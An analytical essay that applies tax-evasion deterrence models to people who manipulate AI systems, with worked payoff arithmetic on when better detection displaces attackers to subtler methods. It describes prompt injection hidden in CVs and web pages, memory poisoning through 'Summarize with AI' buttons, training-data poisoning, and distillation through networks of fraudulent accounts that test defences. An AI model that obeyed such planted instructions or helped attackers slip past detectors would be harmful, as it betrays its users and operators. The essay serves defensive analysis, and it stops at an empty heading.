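# How stronger detection pushes people who manipulate AI systems toward subtler methods

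## Manipulating AI systems, and the tax-evasion model of deterrence

Manipulating an AI system means trying to make it serve someone against the wishes of its operator or users. For example, a shopkeeper might plant a sentence on a web page so that chatbots will recommend the shop, or a company might open thousands of accounts under false names to copy a rival's model. Operators try to detect manipulation and, where they can, punish the people responsible.

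Better detection can affect attackers in two ways. Some give up because manipulation is no longer worth the effort, which is deterrence. Others continue but change their method, target, place or timing, which criminologists call displacement. Anyone spending money on detection needs to know which effect to expect, because an attacker who switches to a method the detector seldom catches still does harm but drops out of the statistics. Tax authorities have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies have. Economists who study tax evasion start from a model of how a taxpayer decides whether to cheat. The model can be applied to AI with a few lines of arithmetic, though some of its assumptions fit AI poorly.

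### Four kinds of manipulation

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as a single run of text. It has no reliable way of telling the two apart, as Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Prompt injection exploits this. The attacker plants an instruction in content that an AI will read, and the model may follow it as if the operator had written it. For example, a job applicant might add a line to a CV that instructs the screening model to rank the application first, using white text on a white background so that the recruiter doesn't see it.

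Many assistants also keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next, and an attacker can try to add to those notes. Security researchers at Microsoft found companies doing this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their web pages. The button opens the reader's assistant with a prewritten request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. In Microsoft's example, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud suppliers, and it strongly recommends the one that planted the note. In 60 days of examining links in email, the researchers found about 50 of these requests from 31 companies, all of them ordinary businesses.

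Manipulating training data is a slower method. Developers train their models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, and anyone who can get text into a collection can try to influence what the model learns. For example, a food supplement maker might publish several hundred articles under different names, all linking its product to recovery from some illness, in the hope that the next generation of chatbots will repeat the link. Any effect would take months to appear, and the company may never learn whether a developer included the articles in its training data.

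The fourth kind of manipulation copies a model's abilities without changing its behaviour. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. It is a normal technique, which developers use to make small, cheap versions of their own models. It becomes manipulation when someone extracts the answers of another company's model on a large scale and against its terms, usually through fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories used some 24,000 such accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. A single request from such a campaign can look like any customer's request for help with data analysis. Developers can recognise the campaign when tens of thousands of variations on that request arrive from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

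### Detection and penalties in practice

Filters, the cheapest form of detection, compare incoming text with known patterns and block what matches. Classifiers are models trained to flag inputs or patterns of use that look like manipulation. Microsoft defends against planted instructions with filters, techniques for separating the user's own instructions from outside content, controls that let users see and delete what their assistant remembers, and continuous monitoring for new patterns. Anthropic defends against distillation with classifiers, tools for detecting coordination across many accounts, and stricter identity checks for the educational, research and start-up accounts that attackers had most often abused.

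A person usually reviews selected cases more closely than the automatic tools do. Tax economists call this kind of check an audit. Audits cost money, so the tax authority has to choose where to use them. An AI operator might audit an account, an input, a document or a claim about a customer's identity.

All these tools make mistakes, and simple ones produce many false positives, which are legitimate users or inputs wrongly flagged as manipulation. When Khodayari and colleagues searched web pages for phrases typical of prompt injection, they found 31,206 matches but confirmed only 15,387 of them. Much of the rest was innocent writing about prompt injection, such as tutorials, documentation and news stories.

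Operators of AI systems have weaker penalties than a tax system does, since they cannot seize wages or send anyone to prison. Often the only penalty is rejection. The filter removes the planted line or the developer leaves the document out of the training set, and the attacker loses a little work. Operators also ban accounts, and *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on Anthropic's newer defences, describes slowing down accounts that keep trying. On 24 September 2026 Anthropic resumed charging customers for certain requests that its safeguards block, which works as a very small fine. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the share of harmless requests that the classifiers may block at under 0.1%. Operators can also sue, but only if a court can identify and reach the defendant.

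An enforcement escalation raises the chance of catching manipulation, the penalty for it, or both. So far, AI operators have focused almost entirely on the chance of catching it.

### What makes a method subtle

An overt method of manipulation is one that current detection catches fairly often, and a subtle method is one that it seldom catches. Both definitions are relative to a particular detector at a particular time. They don't depend on how clever the method is, how well it works, or whether a person would notice it.

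A recruiter can't see the white line in the CV, but it is plain text to a program that reads the file, and a filter looking for typical phrases will find it at once. Khodayari and colleagues found the same pattern on the web. They examined 1.2 billion web addresses, and about 70% of the planted instructions sat in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments and metadata. These were hidden from people, but the researchers found them all with a keyword search, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases.

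The collection came from a search for 3,963 known phrases, so it includes only instructions overt enough to contain one of them. Nobody can tell from it how many planted instructions use new wording.

A method can also be subtle to a machine but overt to a person. The supplement maker's articles contain no suspicious phrases for a filter to match, but an editor who knows the trade might recognise paid praise in the second paragraph. Detectors also differ from one another. The request for help with data analysis is hard to spot for any detector that examines requests one at a time, but easy to spot with a tool that compares accounts.

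A manipulation method can be hard to see and still have little effect. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues had the models summarise pages containing planted instructions. Compliance was highest among smaller models reading plain text, at 8%. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when models received the page with its structure intact. These instructions were mostly crude, and the trials covered only summarising, so the results are weak evidence about a determined attacker with a well-chosen target. They do show that concealment and effect are separate. Concealment often reduces effect, because an instruction vague enough to pass a filter may also be too vague for the model to act on. The concealment cost is the money, effort or effect an attacker loses by using a subtle method instead of an overt one.

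### The tax evader's calculation

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, treated offenders as ordinary decision-makers. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources in another way. (Expected utility is the average satisfaction from the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.) This view explains crime by differences in people's costs and benefits, without assuming that criminals have a special psychology. Becker wanted to work out how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them, which he pointed out is equivalent to asking how many offences to permit. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this approach to crime to Montesquieu, Beccaria and especially Bentham, after whom economists left it nearly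 untouched for well over a century.

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's reasoning to income tax in 1972, and Shlomo Yitzhaki amended their version in 1974. The taxpayer in the model knows their own income and the tax office does not. Take a single dollar of tax that the taxpayer could evade. Call the probability of detection p, and let the fine be f times the evaded tax. With probability 1 − p nobody notices, and the taxpayer ends up a dollar better off than an honest one. With probability p the tax office finds out, collects the dollar after all and adds the fine, so that the taxpayer ends up f dollars worse off than an honest one. The expected gain from evading the dollar is therefore

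(1 − p) × 1 − p × f = 1 − p(1 + f)

A risk-neutral taxpayer, who cares only about the average outcome, evades whenever the expected gain is positive. This happens when p(1 + f) is below 1, where p is the chance of being caught and f is the fine as a fraction of the evaded tax. If the fine equals the evaded tax, evasion stops paying once the tax office catches half of it. That threshold falls to a quarter if the fine is three times the tax and rises to 83% if the fine is 20% of the tax.

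Detection and penalties can thus substitute for each other. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection deters a risk-neutral person just as well as a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. The second policy costs less to enforce because the authority has to catch fewer people.

Most people are risk-averse, meaning that losing a dollar hurts them more than gaining one pleases them. Polinsky and Shavell note that such people are easier to deter. In the tax model, risk aversion reduces how much people hide but doesn't change the condition for hiding something. A risk-averse taxpayer will still hide something whenever p(1 + f) is below 1, because the risk hardly counts if the sum is small enough. A risk-neutral taxpayer hides everything until detection reaches that threshold and nothing beyond it, whereas a risk-averse one hides a part, and hides less as detection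 improves.

For example, a taxpayer might have an income of 100, owe 30 in tax and face a fine equal to the evaded tax. If their utility rises with the logarithm of income (a standard way of representing moderate risk aversion), the best amount of tax to evade is after-tax income multiplied by (1 − p(1 + f)) and divided by f, where p is the probability of detection and f is the fine per unit of evaded tax, here 1. The taxpayer evades 28 of the 30 at a detection probability of 0.3, 14 at 0.4, 7 at 0.45 and nothing at 0.5. A risk-neutral taxpayer evades the full 30 at any probability below 0.5.

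Allingham and Sandmo set the fine as a share of the undeclared income, so a higher tax rate made each hidden dollar more profitable without raising the fine on it. Yitzhaki instead set it as a multiple of the evaded tax, as many tax codes do, so the gain and the loss grow together. A higher tax rate then reduces evasion, because it makes the taxpayer poorer and so more cautious, a result many economists have found hard to believe. In the example above, with detection at 0.4, raising the rate to 40% lowers the evaded tax from 14 to 12. When the penalty grows in step with the gain, the detection rate needed to stop a risk-neutral cheat is also the same for small sums and large ones. This does not hold for account bans, because the penalty does not grow with the gain.

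### An AI attacker in the same model

Suppose that an attack on an AI system brings the attacker 100 if it goes undetected. Preparing it costs 5 in any case. If the detector catches it, the attacker gains nothing and loses a further 50, perhaps because the operator closes an established account with a good record and a large balance. The expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 100 − 5 − p × 50 = 95 − 150p

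and it falls to zero at p = 0.63. A defender who catches half of all such attacks, and could catch 70% with a better classifier, has a good reason to buy the classifier. The attacker's expected payoff drops from 20 to −10, and the attacks stop.

If the attacker instead loses only a replacement account worth 2, the expected payoff becomes 95 − 102p, which stays positive until p = 0.93. The same classifier still blocks more attacks than the old one did, but it deters nobody, because the expected payoff only falls from 44 to about 24.

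Because the penalty is a fixed sum, attackers with more to gain also keep going at higher detection rates. If an undetected attack is worth 1,000 instead of 100, a penalty of 50 does not stop it until the defender catches 95% of attempts.

Both versions also assume that detection takes away the whole gain. This is true when a filter removes a planted instruction before the model reads it, and roughly true in taxation, where the tax office collects what the taxpayer owed. But a distiller whose account is banned keeps whatever answers it has already collected. Suppose the attacker with the cheap account keeps half of the 100 after being caught. The payoff is then 95 − 52p, so the attacker still comes out 43 ahead even with perfect detection. In this example, detection can deter only if it leaves the attacker with less than 7 of the original 100.

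| Chance of detection | Caught attacker loses 50 | Caught attacker loses 2 | Caught attacker loses 2, keeps half the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 57.5 | 69.5 | 82 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 44 | 69 |
| 0.75 | −17.5 | 18.5 | 56 |
| 0.95 | −47.5 | −1.9 | 45.6 |
| 1 | −55 | −7 | 43 |

How quickly manipulation is detected can matter as much as how often. 许 reports that Anthropic closed some distillers' accounts less than two hours after an attack began. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) puts the overall fall in harvested data at around 90 to 99 percent. If value shrank in proportion to data, an attacker would keep between 1 and 10 of the 100, on both sides of the line.

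Risk aversion works differently here than in the tax model. An attack is usually all or nothing, so the attacker cannot hide just a little, and risk aversion instead lowers the detection rate at which the attacker gives up. An attacker with savings of 100 and the same logarithmic utility as the taxpayer gives up at a detection rate of 0.46 when 50 is at stake, compared with 0.63 under risk neutrality. When only a cheap account is at stake, the rate barely changes, from 0.93 to 0.90, because the attacker has little to lose. Someone running thousands of accounts also faces very little risk overall, because good and bad luck average out across them, so risk neutrality is probably close to the truth for large campaigns.

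### Which assumptions transfer

The model's central assumption, that attackers weigh gains against costs, fits much of what operators see. The companies in Microsoft's collection were doing marketing. Some used ready-made tools, which sellers advertised as a way to improve visibility in AI answers and which reduce the cost of an attempt to almost nothing. Distillers also move quickly to more valuable targets. When Anthropic released a new model during a distillation campaign by the laboratory MiniMax, the laboratory redirected nearly half of the campaign's traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

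The assumption fits other cases less well. The most common template that Khodayari and colleagues found, with some 3,500 instances, is an instruction for any AI reading the page to return random numbers. Nobody earns money directly from this. The site owners presumably want to expose or annoy automated visitors, which could count as a gain, but it is hard to say how large that gain is or what would outweigh it.

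The first weakness in the comparison with tax evasion is that distillers are harder to penalise. A taxpayer has a name, an address and property that the state can seize, whereas a distiller uses disposable accounts. Anthropic describes proxy services that resell access to its models and run networks of fraudulent accounts, replacing each account that is banned. It says one network held more than 20,000 accounts at once. The law adds little so far. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that when Anthropic asked the US government for help against the Chinese company Alibaba, existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. An operator in this position cannot save money in the way Polinsky and Shavell describe, by using a higher fine to make up for a lower chance of detection, unless somebody first finds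 an effective penalty.

Repetition is another difficulty. People file a tax return once a year, and an auditor who finds something wrong can go back over earlier years. An attacker whose attempt fails can try again in a minute. If the defender catches 90% of attempts by the attacker with the cheap account, just short of the stopping point, each attempt is worth 3.2 on average. An attacker who needs only one success and keeps trying until it comes will make ten attempts on average. Subtracting 50 for the ten attempts and 18 for the nine failures from the 100 gained leaves 32. The catch rate is therefore a poor measure of protection, since every attacker who keeps trying in this way eventually succeeds. Repetition doesn't move the stopping point, because an attempt that is worth making once is worth making again. Limits that tighten with each failed attempt make repetition less useful to the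 attacker, provided that the operator can tell that the attempts come from the same person.

The arithmetic above also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of being caught. That roughly describes random tax audits, but often not software, because a filter that passes a certain input today will pass the same input tomorrow. Imagine a detector that always catches the same 70% of the variants of an attack, with the heavier penalty of 50 in force. An attacker planning a single success should stay away, since 0.7 is above the stopping point of 0.63. For an attacker who can reuse a variant, finding one that passes costs about 128 on average in failed attempts, but the detection rate is then zero until the defender changes the detector. Each undetected use brings in 95, so the second use puts the attacker ahead. Attackers do test defenses. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence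 Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory issued in September 2026 by three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes distillers evaluating the quality of the answers they receive to spot defensive countermeasures.

Finally, the tax model assumes that the state can punish anyone it catches, at no cost beyond that of catching them. The US advisory named six Chinese companies. The next day Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reported that China's commerce ministry had called the allegations groundless and threatened to respond if the United States acted on them. There is no ordinary way to penalize such an attacker, even once caught, and a country that tries may harm itself. By contrast, the 31 companies in Microsoft's collection trade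 under their own names, so a regulator or an angry customer can find them. The same detector might deter a marketing firm altogether but have almost no effect on a foreign laboratory's decision to attack.

### One method only

An analyst can handle most of these difficulties by changing the numbers, for example by using a smaller penalty, letting a share of the gain survive detection, or lowering p for attackers who test. But the taxpayer in the model of Allingham, Sandmo and Yitzhaki can only hide income or declare it, the attacker in the example can only attack or stop, and no choice of numbers adds another option. Once detection passes the stopping point, the attacker can only stop. Every attacker who abandons the method therefore counts as a success for deterrence, because the model leaves out displacement to other methods.

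Becker's general account also included the income a person could earn from other illegal activities as an influence on whether that person offends. Distillers have such alternatives. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers' software switches automatically to another access route when a provider blocks the one in use, and according to 许, Anthropic has warned that attackers can turn to other companies' less protected models. The attacker with 50 at stake, facing a detection rate of 0.7 and an expected loss of 10, has a reason to drop this attack. Whether the attacker also gives up manipulation depends on the alternatives, and a subtler method is the better choice if its expected gain is even slightly above zero.

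## Calculating when detection pushes attackers to subtler methods

The attacker in the earlier example has 100 to gain, 5 to spend and 50 to lose. If p is the chance of being caught, the attacker expects 95 − 150p from an overt attack and stops once p reaches 0.63. An attacker who also has a subtle method gives up the overt one at a lower p and may never stop attacking.

### The switching point

Suppose the subtle method brings in only 60, because concealment weakens the attack, and costs 30 to prepare, but the detector catches it just 5% of the time. The penalty is still 50. The attacker expects to gain 0.95 × 60 = 57, spends 30 on preparation and expects to lose 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 in penalties, which leaves 24.5.

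At low detection rates the subtle method isn't worth the trouble. If the detector catches 20% of overt attacks, the overt method pays 65. Each further percentage point of detection takes 1.5 off that figure, but the subtle method goes on paying 24.5, because the improvement only affects attacks that the detector can recognise. The two methods pay the same when

95 − 150p = 24.5

which gives p = 70.5 / 150 = 0.47. Above 0.47 the attacker uses the subtle method. Raising detection to the old quitting point of 0.63 achieves nothing more, since the attacker has already abandoned the method that the detector is good at catching.

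The same calculation works for any numbers. Let the overt method bring in G and cost c, let F be the penalty, and let V be the expected payoff of the subtle method. The attacker switches at

p* = (G − c − V) / (G + F)

provided that V is above zero. If V is zero or less, the subtle method never pays and the attacker simply quits, as in the one-method model.

A heavier penalty makes the attacker switch at a lower probability of detection. Doubling it to 100 lowers the subtle payoff only slightly, to 22, but the overt payoff becomes 95 − 200p, so the attacker switches at 0.37. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006), a law review article on why offenders cover their tracks, bases a theory of enforcement on this effect. A penalty discourages an offence, but it also gives anyone who still commits it more reason to hide it.

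Sanchirico also pointed out that money spent on hiding counts as part of the punishment. The attacker in the example would make 95 with no detection, but makes only 24.5 after the switch. Of the 70.5 lost, 43 comes from reduced effect, 25 from extra preparation, and only 2.5 from penalties. That loss deters some people. Someone who could earn 30 honestly with the same time and money gives up manipulation at a detection rate of 0.43, before reaching the switch.

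### What the switch does to harm

The simplest measure of harm is the attacker's expected undetected gain. By that measure, the overt method does harm of 100 × (1 − p), which has fallen to 53 just before the attacker switches, and the subtle method does harm of 57. Harm therefore rises by 4 when p passes 0.47, then stays at 57 however good the detector becomes at catching overt attacks.

A defender relying on the one-method model would expect harm of 40 at a detection rate of 0.60 and none at 0.70. The defender's records would seem to confirm this, because the detector used to catch 47 of every 100 attempts and now catches 5.

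Whether an upgrade was a mistake depends on the starting detection rate. Raising detection from 0.30 to 0.60 crosses the switching point and still cuts harm from 70 to 57, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.60 increases harm from 55 to 57. The dividing line is a starting rate of 0.43, at which the overt method does as much harm as the subtle one.

Why should harm rise at the switch at all, when the attacker is no better off? At the switching point both methods leave the attacker with the same profit, and profit is what the attack brings in minus preparation and expected penalties. The method with the higher expenses must therefore bring in more, and if harm equals gain it also does more harm. So net harm rises at the switch when the extra cost of preparing the subtle method is greater than the expected penalties it avoids:

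change in harm = (k − c) − F × (p* − q)

Here k is the cost of preparing the subtle method and q is the chance of catching it. In the example, the subtle method costs 25 more to prepare but saves 0.42 × 50 = 21 in expected penalties, which accounts for the rise of 4.

Small changes to the example reverse the result. If the subtle method gains only 40, its payoff drops to 5.5, the attacker keeps using the overt method until detection is near 0.60, and harm falls from about 40 to 38. If the subtle method gains 60 but costs 55, it loses money on average, so the attacker quits when detection reaches 0.63 and harm falls to zero.

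| Change to the example | Attacker leaves the overt method at | Harm just before | Harm just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 53 | 57 |
| Subtle method gains 40, not 60 | 0.60 | 40 | 38 |
| Subtle method costs 55, not 30 | 0.63 | 37 | 0 |
| Subtle method costs 10, not 30 | 0.34 | 66 | 57 |
| Caught attacker loses 2, not 50 | 0.67 | 33 | 57 |

The bottom row is the most worrying for operators of AI systems because it describes an attacker who can replace an account cheaply. This attacker has almost no penalties to avoid, so the only reason to spend more on concealment is to get more attacks through. When the attacker switches to a subtler method, harm rises by nearly the full extra cost of preparation. With no penalties at all, switching to a method that costs more to prepare always raises harm on this measure.

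Detection doesn't make attackers switch methods if getting caught barely hurts them. The distiller with a cheap account who keeps half the gain after being caught still nets 43 with the current method under perfect detection. The subtle method would net about 28, so this attacker neither stops nor switches.

In the base example, holding detection just below 0.47 saves at most 4 units of harm compared with going past the point where attackers switch, and the defender has to know that point precisely. Stopping at 0.40 to be safe allows harm of 60, which is worse than the 57 allowed past the switch. When accounts are cheap, holding detection below the switching point saves up to 24 units, but the defender still has to know what the subtle method costs the attacker. The alternative is to improve detection of the subtle method too, which becomes unprofitable for the attacker once the defender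 catches 27% of it.

### Attackers who differ in skill and stakes

Real attackers don't all switch at the same detection rate. If an attacker's gains are half as large, with the same costs and the same penalty of 50, the subtle method would bring in 28.5 on average and cost 32.5. This attacker never uses it and quits when detection reaches 45%. An attacker with ten times the usual gains would keep going until detection reached 95% in the one-method model, but abandons the overt method at 44% when the subtle one is available.

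When the high-stakes attacker switches methods, harm rises only slightly, from 564 to 570. This attacker has so much to gain that preparation and penalties hardly affect the choice, so it picks whichever method gets more past detection. Once that is the subtle method, better detection of the overt one has no effect.

Enforcement thus sorts people by what they stand to gain. Langlais (2007), in *Too much or not enough crimes?*, found a similar sorting in a model where criminals can spend money to protect their gains in case of arrest. The law sorts people into those who don't offend, those who offend without protecting their gains, and those who offend and protect them. By the same logic, the rich would be more likely than people on ordinary incomes to pay for elaborate ways of hiding income.

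Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, reaches the same view of high-stakes attackers from a model of computer security. A complex attack that touches several of a company's systems is more powerful than a simple attack on one system, but it leaves traces in each, and a defender who connects those traces can recognise the whole campaign. Once the defender is good enough at connecting them, the complex attack is no longer worthwhile. Bono argues that attackers with a great deal to gain, such as governments attacking important infrastructure, then switch to the simple attack and keep the same target.

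The attacker's skill also affects whether switching raises or lowers harm. A skilled attacker who can prepare the subtle method for 10 switches at a detection rate of 0.34. Harm then falls from 66 to 57, because two in three overt attacks were still getting through. A less skilled attacker who has to spend 50 doesn't switch until the detection rate reaches 0.60. By then detection has cut the harm to 40, and the switch raises it back to 57. The biggest jumps in harm come from attackers for whom concealment is only just worthwhile.

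The effect of stronger detection on total harm depends on how many attackers quit for each one that switches to the subtle method. Suppose there are 60 small attackers, who have half the usual gains, and 40 others with the usual gains. With a penalty of 50, raising detection from 0.44 to 0.50 makes all 60 small attackers quit and all 40 others switch. Total harm falls from 3,920 to 2,280, even though each of the 40 now does slightly more harm. With cheap accounts and a penalty of 2, the small attackers don't quit until detection reaches 0.87. Raising detection from 0.65 to 0.70 then makes the 40 switch but nobody quit, and total harm rises from 2,450 to 3,180.

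### Attackers who divide their effort

So far each attacker has used one method at a time. A team of several people can use both at once and shift a little effort from one to the other as detection improves.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, have a theorem about this case, which they call detection deflection. They are economists in the US Federal Reserve System, writing in a personal capacity about attacks on AI agents in finance. Their attacker has one unit of effort to divide between a channel that the defender can monitor and one that the defender can't. A unit of return in the monitored channel shrinks as the defender spends more on detection:

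a_D = h_D × e^(−S)

Here S is detection spending, h_D is the return with no detection, and e is the constant 2.718. The return in the unmonitored channel, a_U, stays the same. Both channels have diminishing returns, so that putting effort x into a channel yields its return multiplied by x^α, with α between 0 and 1. The attacker does best by putting this share of effort into the unmonitored channel:

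share = 1 / (1 + (a_D / a_U)^(1/(1 − α)))

When α = 0.5, the exponent is 2. If the two channels start out equally rewarding, the subtler channel's share with no detection spending is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. One unit of spending cuts the monitored channel's return to 0.37 of its old value. The square of 0.37 is 0.135, so the subtler channel's share rises to 1 / 1.135, or 88%. The same spending would raise it to 78% with α at 0.2 and to over 99% with α at 0.8. The closer α is to 1, the more the attacker's response resembles the all-at-once switch in the worked example.

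Nagaraj and Lee conclude that detection increases the harm done through the channel that nobody can monitor. In the case above, the attacker's return from that channel rises from 0.71 to 0.94, but the return from the monitored channel falls by much more, from 0.71 to 0.13, so the total drops from 1.41 to 1.07. In their own numerical example, the unmonitored return rises from 0.15 to 0.40, while the total, calculated from their formula, falls from 1.08 to 0.40.

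Stronger detection has to lower the total undetected return. In this theorem, concealment doesn't reduce the attacker's return and there are no penalties, so that total is also the attacker's profit, and making one option worse can't raise the profit of an attacker who was already choosing the best mix. Detection can therefore do net damage only if a unit of unmonitored return is more harmful than a unit of monitored return. In the example, it would need to be two and a half times as harmful. Nagaraj and Lee have a reason to think it might be, because they place irreversible events, such as the corruption of a payments ledger, in the unmonitored channel. But this is an assumption about where the worst attacks happen, and it doesn't follow from the formula.

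A more serious limitation is that the attacker's total effort is fixed at one. The attacker cannot respond to detection by working less, so deterrence is impossible by assumption. Suppose instead that the attacker chooses how much total effort to make, and that each unit reduces the attacker's payoff by a fixed amount, set so that the attacker starts with half a unit in each channel. After one unit of detection spending, the attacker cuts monitored effort from 0.5 to 0.07 and leaves unmonitored effort at 0.5. The unmonitored share still rises to 88%, exactly as in the theorem, but this is because the attacker has given up most of the monitored work rather than moved it to the unmonitored channel.

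So a rising share of subtle attacks is evidence of displacement only if the number of subtle attacks also rises. A group with a fixed staff and orders to keep attacking might roughly fit the theorem's assumption, because it has to keep the same people busy whatever happens. A marketing firm that buys manipulation tools when they pay for themselves is closer to the version with a price.

Nagaraj and Lee also divide a fixed budget between detection and prevention, which they define as removing a dangerous capability from the AI system entirely. Above a certain level of attacker capability, the best detection budget in their model is zero. Displacement accounts for a fairly modest part of that result. In their illustration, the threshold is 2.46, and the same formula gives 3.69 with no deflection. The rest comes from how well prevention works against the most serious attacks in their model.

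An attacker who can choose how much to do appears in Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. (In a Stackelberg model one side moves first and the other responds to what it sees.) Attacker and defender race to find the same weakness in an AI system. The attacker pays for search effort in advance and, after winning the race, profits until the defender repairs the damage. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker's best effort is zero once

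m × μ ≥ v × r / c

where m is the rate at which the defender finds weaknesses, μ is the rate of repair after a break-in, v is the attacker's benefit per unit of time, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost of a unit of effort.

Before that point, better detection can make the attacker work harder. Suppose the right-hand side is 100, and r and the repair rate are both 1. When the defender's discovery rate is 4, the attacker puts in 16 units of effort and succeeds 80% of the time. At a discovery rate of 25, the attacker puts in 25 units but succeeds only half the time. At a rate of 64, effort is back to 16 units and success is down to 20%, and at 100 the attacker gives up. An operator who saw attackers trying harder after an upgrade might think it had made things worse, even though attacks were succeeding less often.

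Majumdar and Chavan let the attacker quit but not switch to a second method. Nagaraj and Lee include a second method but leave out quitting, so neither result can settle whether a given attacker will be deterred or displaced. Answering that question takes a model with both options, even one as crude as the worked example.

### Tax revenue that doesn't respond to enforcement

Concealment can also cancel out enforcement in tax theory. *Catch Laffer If You Can* (Distefano and Reito, 2025) models a government that sets a tax rate and a taxpayer who then earns either a fixed income or nothing. A taxpayer with income either declares it all or hides it all. A taxpayer who hides income can put effort into concealing it, the tax agency can put effort into finding it, and the chance of detection depends on both. A taxpayer who is caught pays a fine proportional to the evaded tax.

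Surprisingly, more effective audits or larger fines don't change how much a government collects if it sets the tax rate to raise as much money as possible from risk-neutral taxpayers who all evade.

The effectiveness of an audit, the size of the fine relative to the tax, and the tax rate matter only through their product. This product determines how much is at stake for both sides, and therefore how hard the taxpayer works to hide and how hard the agency looks. Raising it increases revenue at first. Past a certain point, though, taxpayers hide so well that audits seldom succeed, the agency cuts back on them, and revenue falls. A government whose revenue is at its peak already has the best product. If its best tax rate is 40% and audits become a third more effective, it does best by cutting the rate to 30%, which restores the old product, efforts and revenue.

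In this game, better enforcement leads to lower taxes, not higher revenue. But a government that kept its rate fixed below the peak would collect more with better audits, as Distefano and Reito show for a legal ceiling on the rate. They also find that the result can fail in other ways. If some people always pay honestly, better enforcement can reduce the maximum revenue. If taxpayers are risk-averse, revenue still doesn't depend on the size of the fine, but better audits could raise or lower it. And a large enough increase in enforcement can lead taxpayers to declare their income some of the time, in which case the result no longer applies.

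AI operators usually have no equivalent of a tax rate that they can cut. For example, they can't set how much a shop gains in extra sales by planting instructions for chatbots. The bend in the revenue curve does carry over. In this game, concealment grows smoothly with the stakes and there is no separate subtle method to switch to, but stronger enforcement can still be counterproductive if concealment increases faster than detection.

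### Whether the premises hold

The worked example assumes that attackers compare payoffs, which requires them to know roughly how often the detector catches each method. If they misjudge these rates, the error can help the defender. An attacker who thinks the detection rate for the overt method is 0.40 when it is really 0.60 keeps using that method and does 40 units of harm, where a well-informed attacker would do 57. An attacker who thinks the rate is 0.50 when it is really 0.30 switches to the subtler method too early and does 57 units of harm instead of 70.

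Evidence from taxpayers is mixed on whether people respond to detection rates as the model assumes. In experiments by Cummings and colleagues, cited by Distefano and Reito, more frequent audits increased honest reporting in South Africa and reduced it in Botswana, though a very large increase in audit frequency raised it in both countries. Attackers on AI systems probably fit the model better than taxpayers do, because they learn within hours that an input was rejected or an account was closed, and those who run thousands of attempts can estimate a detection rate quite well.

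The second premise is that a subtle method exists and the attacker has the resources to use it. Sanchirico collected examples of how much money and effort hiding can take, mostly from companies that wanted to leave no evidence for investigators. Shredding documents is cheap, but getting employees to do it is not, and firms hire staff or outside auditors to check. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen laid off some of the people who handled its shredding, the paper piled up. At companies that avoid writing things down, people forget what they agreed. Even lying takes work, since a liar who wants to go undetected has to check the story against everything an investigator might check.

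If hiding is that expensive for attackers on AI systems, many will quit instead of switching to subtler methods. But a small drop in the cost of hiding can undo this deterrence. Suppose the defender catches 70% of overt attacks and the subtle method costs 55. The attacker has no profitable option, so harm is zero. If someone then sells a tool that lowers the cost to 54, the subtle method earns an average profit of half a unit, and harm rises from zero to 57 even though the detector hasn't changed. Attackers may also develop the cheaper method themselves, and *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022) finds that deterring detectable fraud too strongly can give fraudsters a reason to do so.

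The most doubtful assumption is that subtle methods do comparable harm. For simplicity, the calculation sets harm equal to the attacker's gain, but a company that gains 60 from a planted recommendation might do 10 or 600 in harm to the people who follow it. In the base example, harm rises when attackers switch to the subtle method as long as it does at least 0.93 times as much harm per unit of gain as the overt one. With cheap accounts the figure is 0.58, so harm would rise even if subtle attacks did considerably less harm per unit of gain.

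Published models disagree on whether this shift helps the defender because they assume opposite answers. Bono assumes that the simple attack is weaker than the complex one, and that complex attacks stop being worthwhile at some point. Attackers who switch to the simple attack therefore do less damage, and the defender should welcome the switch. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the attacker moves toward catastrophic harm. A defender has to find out which assumption is closer to the truth for each pair of methods. Rewording a planted instruction to pass a filter often weakens it, but an attacker who turns to corrupting training data could reach every user of the next model.

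## Planning for attackers who keep developing new ways to hide

The worked example assumes that the subtle method already exists and that the detector always catches 5% of it. Over a longer period, both assumptions may fail, because attackers can put resources into developing methods that no detector recognises, and defenders into learning to recognise them. Baha (2022), in *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive criminals*, imagines a decision-maker who doubles monitoring capacity, sees detected fraud fall, and can't tell whether there is less fraud or only a different kind.

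Economists who model this contest give conflicting advice. Baha concludes that too much enforcement can backfire, while Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, conclude that too little enforcement can be wasted. Bono finds that attackers facing a growing defence may invest more at first and less later. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about how long a new method stays hidden and whether the defender can set that time in advance.

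### A detector that may have stopped working

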